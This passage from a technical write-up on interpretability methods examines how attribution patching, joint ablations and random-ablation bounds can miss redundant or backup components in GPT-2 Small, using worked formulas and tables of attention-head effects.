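where $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in what bypasses it, and $\bar H$ is the average matrix of second derivatives of the metric over the region between the four runs. The interaction vanishes if the later layers simply add the two changes. AtP's leading error, $\tfrac12\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta$, depends on curvature along the component's own change. The interaction depends on curvature between that change and the bypass's change, so it remains in the score even if we replace AtP with exact patching.

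They measured these quantities in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sentences like the one about John and Mary, and paired each with a corrupted prompt containing three unrelated names. Their metric was the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one.

| Head | Role | Restoration gain | Removal loss | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
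| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | 0.378 | −0.443 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | 0.113 | −0.368 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | +1.062 |
| 3.0 | Detects the repeated name | 0.000 | 0.544 | +0.544 |

Head 9.9 has the largest gain of all 144 heads, but almost nine-tenths of that gain disappears when the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt. Removing head 9.6 on its own improves the model's answer. Head 9.6 ranks ninth and head 9.9 sixteenth by the absolute size of the removal loss.

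Ranking heads by restoration gain instead of removal loss misses different ones. Nine heads in the circuit detect the repeated name or pass on information that helps detect it. All nine are in the top 26 by removal loss, but only head 5.5 is in the top 26 by restoration gain. The corrupted prompt has no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads gives later heads a signal they can't use without the others.

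The agreement between the rankings by loss and by gain depends heavily on the corrupted prompt. When the two prompts differed only in whether one noun was singular or plural, the correlation was 0.996. On the John and Mary sentences, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used unrelated names. With unrelated names in GPT-2 Medium, it was only 0.15. Choosing a very similar prompt to suppress interactions isn't a general solution, because with swapped names all four induction heads fell out of the top 26 by removal loss, including head 5.5, which had been second.

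Tests on artificial models may not reveal the problem. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also checked 129 small transformers compiled from programs as a benchmark for methods like these. In 99 of them, every interaction was practically zero, because each operation reads a separate part of the residual stream.

Kramár and colleagues briefly tried using AtP\* to estimate the effects of restoration. On their set of John and Mary sentences, its estimates matched the measured effects noticeably less well than they did for removal, and the researchers had no satisfactory explanation. A gradient score that works for one direction of patching may therefore not work for the other.

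### Ablating components together

The most direct test for redundancy is to remove several components at once and compare the joint loss with the sum of the separate ones. For two components,

$$\text{loss}(A,B) = \text{loss}(A) + \text{loss}(B) + x(A,B)$$

where $x(A,B)$ is their cross-interaction. If it is positive, each component matters more once the other is gone. If it is negative, each matters less, as when one component supplies the other's input. In both redundant models above it is +1, so it doesn't distinguish overdetermination from preemption. For larger sets, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the joint loss is the sum of the separate losses plus one such term for every subset of two or more components.

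An ablation experiment on GPT-2 Small showed partial redundancy between MLP layers. The prompts stated that an event lasted from a year such as 1732 to "17", so the model had to complete a later year. The metric was the average logit of the two-digit endings later than the start year minus the average logit of the others. Ablating MLP 1 lowered it by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107. The joint drop exceeds the sum of the separate drops by 0.216, so the cross-interaction is +0.216, about a fifth of the joint drop. Scoring the layers separately would detect both but understate their combined effect.

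Other pairs had negative cross-interactions. Ablating MLP 0 made each of the next three layers matter less, which fits an earlier description of these layers as a chain. In the John and Mary circuit, some heads locate the repeated name and later heads suppress it. All 36 pairings of a locating head with a suppressing head had negative cross-interactions.

Ablating more heads does not always have a larger effect. Ablating the 26 heads of the John and Mary circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, whereas ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit help slightly when the circuit is intact, since ablating them alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is ablated, they push toward the wrong name, and ablating them raises the logit difference by 1.08. We therefore can't interpret the effect of a joint ablation as the sum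 of what each head does in the intact model.

The main obstacle to joint ablation is the number of possible sets. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form a manageable 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Its 36,864 MLP neurons form about 680 million pairs, even without treating each token position separately.

Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise, adding one component at a time to the ablated set and always choosing the one that does the most damage. This can work for the MLP layers, where each layer has a visible effect. It gives no guidance in the levelling-off model, because ablating any single component there has no effect.

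Components can also be patched in blocks. Kramár and colleagues tried this with fixed blocks of 2 to 250 components, measuring each block and then testing the members of the most important blocks separately. They did this to find single components faster, but a block whose effect far exceeds the sum of its members' effects would also reveal redundancy. The block has to contain both redundant components, though, and two components chosen at random from 100,000 have only about a 1 in 400 chance of sharing a block of 250.

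### Ablating again once the primary components are gone

A search for backups is much smaller if we already know which components they might replace. We can ablate that primary set $P$, measure every other component's removal loss in the damaged model, and compare it with the loss in the intact model. The increase is

$$\big[Y(P) - Y(P \cup \{n\})\big] - \big[Y(\varnothing) - Y(\{n\})\big]$$

where $Y$ of a set is the metric after ablating that set. This is just the cross-interaction between $P$ and $n$, and it takes one more forward pass per component instead of one per pair. Mueller suggests ablating again in this way to find cases of preemption. According to Ahmad and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Gong and colleagues retrieves backup components by the same kind of increase.

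Vaidyanathan and colleagues provide the numbers for the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues identified in GPT-2 Small. The last column adds their measured cross-interactions to the losses in the intact model.

| Backup head | Removal loss, intact model | Removal loss, name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 | 0.052 | 0.312 |
| 11.2 | −0.359 | 0.237 |
| 10.6 | 0.177 | 0.274 |
| 11.9 | 0.045 | 0.111 |
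| 9.7 | 0.336 | 0.364 |
| 10.1 | 0.110 | 0.127 |
| 9.0 | −0.024 | −0.015 |
| 10.10 | 0.113 | 0.098 |

Heads 10.2 and 11.2 behave like backups, since they become much more useful once the name movers are gone. Heads 10.1, 9.0 and 10.10 hardly change, although Wang and colleagues had found that they act much like name movers. The table is evidence against these three being redundant with the name movers, although their negative interactions with the rest of the model could suggest that they are. A single component's interaction shows that its effect depends on something else in the model, but doesn't identify what.

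These heads may be on the list partly because of how they were originally selected, since a head could pass the 2% threshold after the ablation even if its effect was just as large before. The two experiments also used different replacement activations, so their measurements aren't directly comparable.

Repeated ablation needs a primary component to remove first, and the levelling-off model has none. In the silent-backup model, removing $A$ would expose $B$, but we would first need the direct effect or the AtP score to find $A$. Recomputing the AtP scores after removing $A$ would also find $B$, which is now active and has a slope of 1. This would take a single backward pass instead of a forward pass per component, but it would still have all of AtP's other errors.

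Restoring clean activations doesn't reveal the silent backup, because its activation is zero on both prompts and the patch changes nothing. Mueller proposes a broader test, in which researchers also inject high activations into inactive components. Setting $b$ to 1 on the corrupted prompt would raise the output to 1. But any component that writes in the direction of the answer would pass this test, even if the model never activates it in that situation. We would still need to ablate $A$ to check whether $B$ takes over.

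A larger effect in a damaged model isn't always a sign of backup either. The heads outside the John and Mary circuit changed from helpful to harmful when the circuit was removed, which we wouldn't expect from the model's normal operation.

### Random joint ablations and the bound on missed effects

Kramár and colleagues use random joint ablations to check whether AtP\* has missed anything important. In each run, they add each component to the ablated set independently with a small probability $p$, patch the set together and record the effect. They estimate the effect of component $n$ as the average effect in runs that included it minus the average effect in runs that left it out.

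Every run provides evidence about every component. With 100,000 components and $p = 0.01$, each run patches about 1,000 of them, so 10,000 runs patch each component about 100 times. Patching the components one at a time would take 100,000 runs. The estimates are noisy because the other patched components also affect the output.

The researchers then convert the estimates into a bound. They set aside the components that AtP\* ranks highest (1,024 in their examples), since they will patch these individually anyway. For each remaining component, they use a one-sided Welch's t-test, which compares two averages with different variances, to test the hypothesis that its effect is at least some threshold $\theta$ in size. If they can reject this hypothesis for every component, which they check using the largest p-value, they conclude that AtP\* has missed no effect as large as $\theta$. The bound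 is the lowest threshold that passes, and they report it at confidence levels of 90%, 99% and 99.9%.

In one of their examples, the bound settled on the largest missed effect fairly early. In another, on a set of many prompts, AtP\* had missed nothing large, and the bound kept falling as they added runs. The test assumes that the measured effects are roughly normally distributed and not skewed. They report that this tended to be true when they checked, and suggest resampling the data instead, which is more reliable but takes more compute.

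It also assumes that effects roughly add up. To see what happens when they don't, Kramár and colleagues suppose that each pair of components has an interaction $\sigma_{nn'}$, the joint effect minus the two separate effects. They show that the expected estimate is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat I(n)\big] = I(n) + p\sum_{n' \neq n} \sigma_{nn'}$$

Including $n$ in the set adds its own effect plus its interaction with every other component in the set. Each of those components is included with probability $p$. All other terms have the same average in runs with and without $n$, so they cancel. The bias is therefore $p$ times the sum of $n$'s interactions with the other components. Kramár and colleagues tried probabilities of 0.01 and 0.03, after finding early on that larger values worked less well.

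A small $p$ doesn't guarantee a small bias, because a component may interact with thousands of others. Suppose its own effect is −0.05 and its interactions sum to +5. At $p = 0.01$, the bias is +0.05, so the expected estimate is zero. With enough runs, the bound could fall below 0.05 and wrongly exclude this component. Relying on the bound therefore requires assuming that the summed interactions are small.

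Even when the bias is negligible, the bound doesn't rule out a large joint effect from redundant components. In the levelling-off model, $A$ and $B$ have individual effects of zero and an interaction of −1. At $p = 0.01$, the expected estimate for each is −0.01, and only one run in 10,000 ablates both. A small probability reduces the bias by making the estimates insensitive to joint effects.

Larger values of $p$ would reveal the redundant pair. In both toy models, the expected estimate for each component is $-p$, which averages −0.5 over all probabilities from 0 to 1. This average is the Shapley value, a standard way in game theory to divide a joint result among the participants. It assigns half of the output to $A$ and half to $B$, even in the silent-backup model, where $A$ produces all of the output until we remove it. The Shapley value therefore measures a component's average effect across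 different sets of ablated components, not its effect in the intact model.

The bound that Kramár and colleagues compute applies only to removing one component while all the others stay in place, so it can't show that a redundant component is unimportant. Even with a correct bound of 0.02 at 99.9% confidence, ablating $A$ and $B$ together could remove the entire output.
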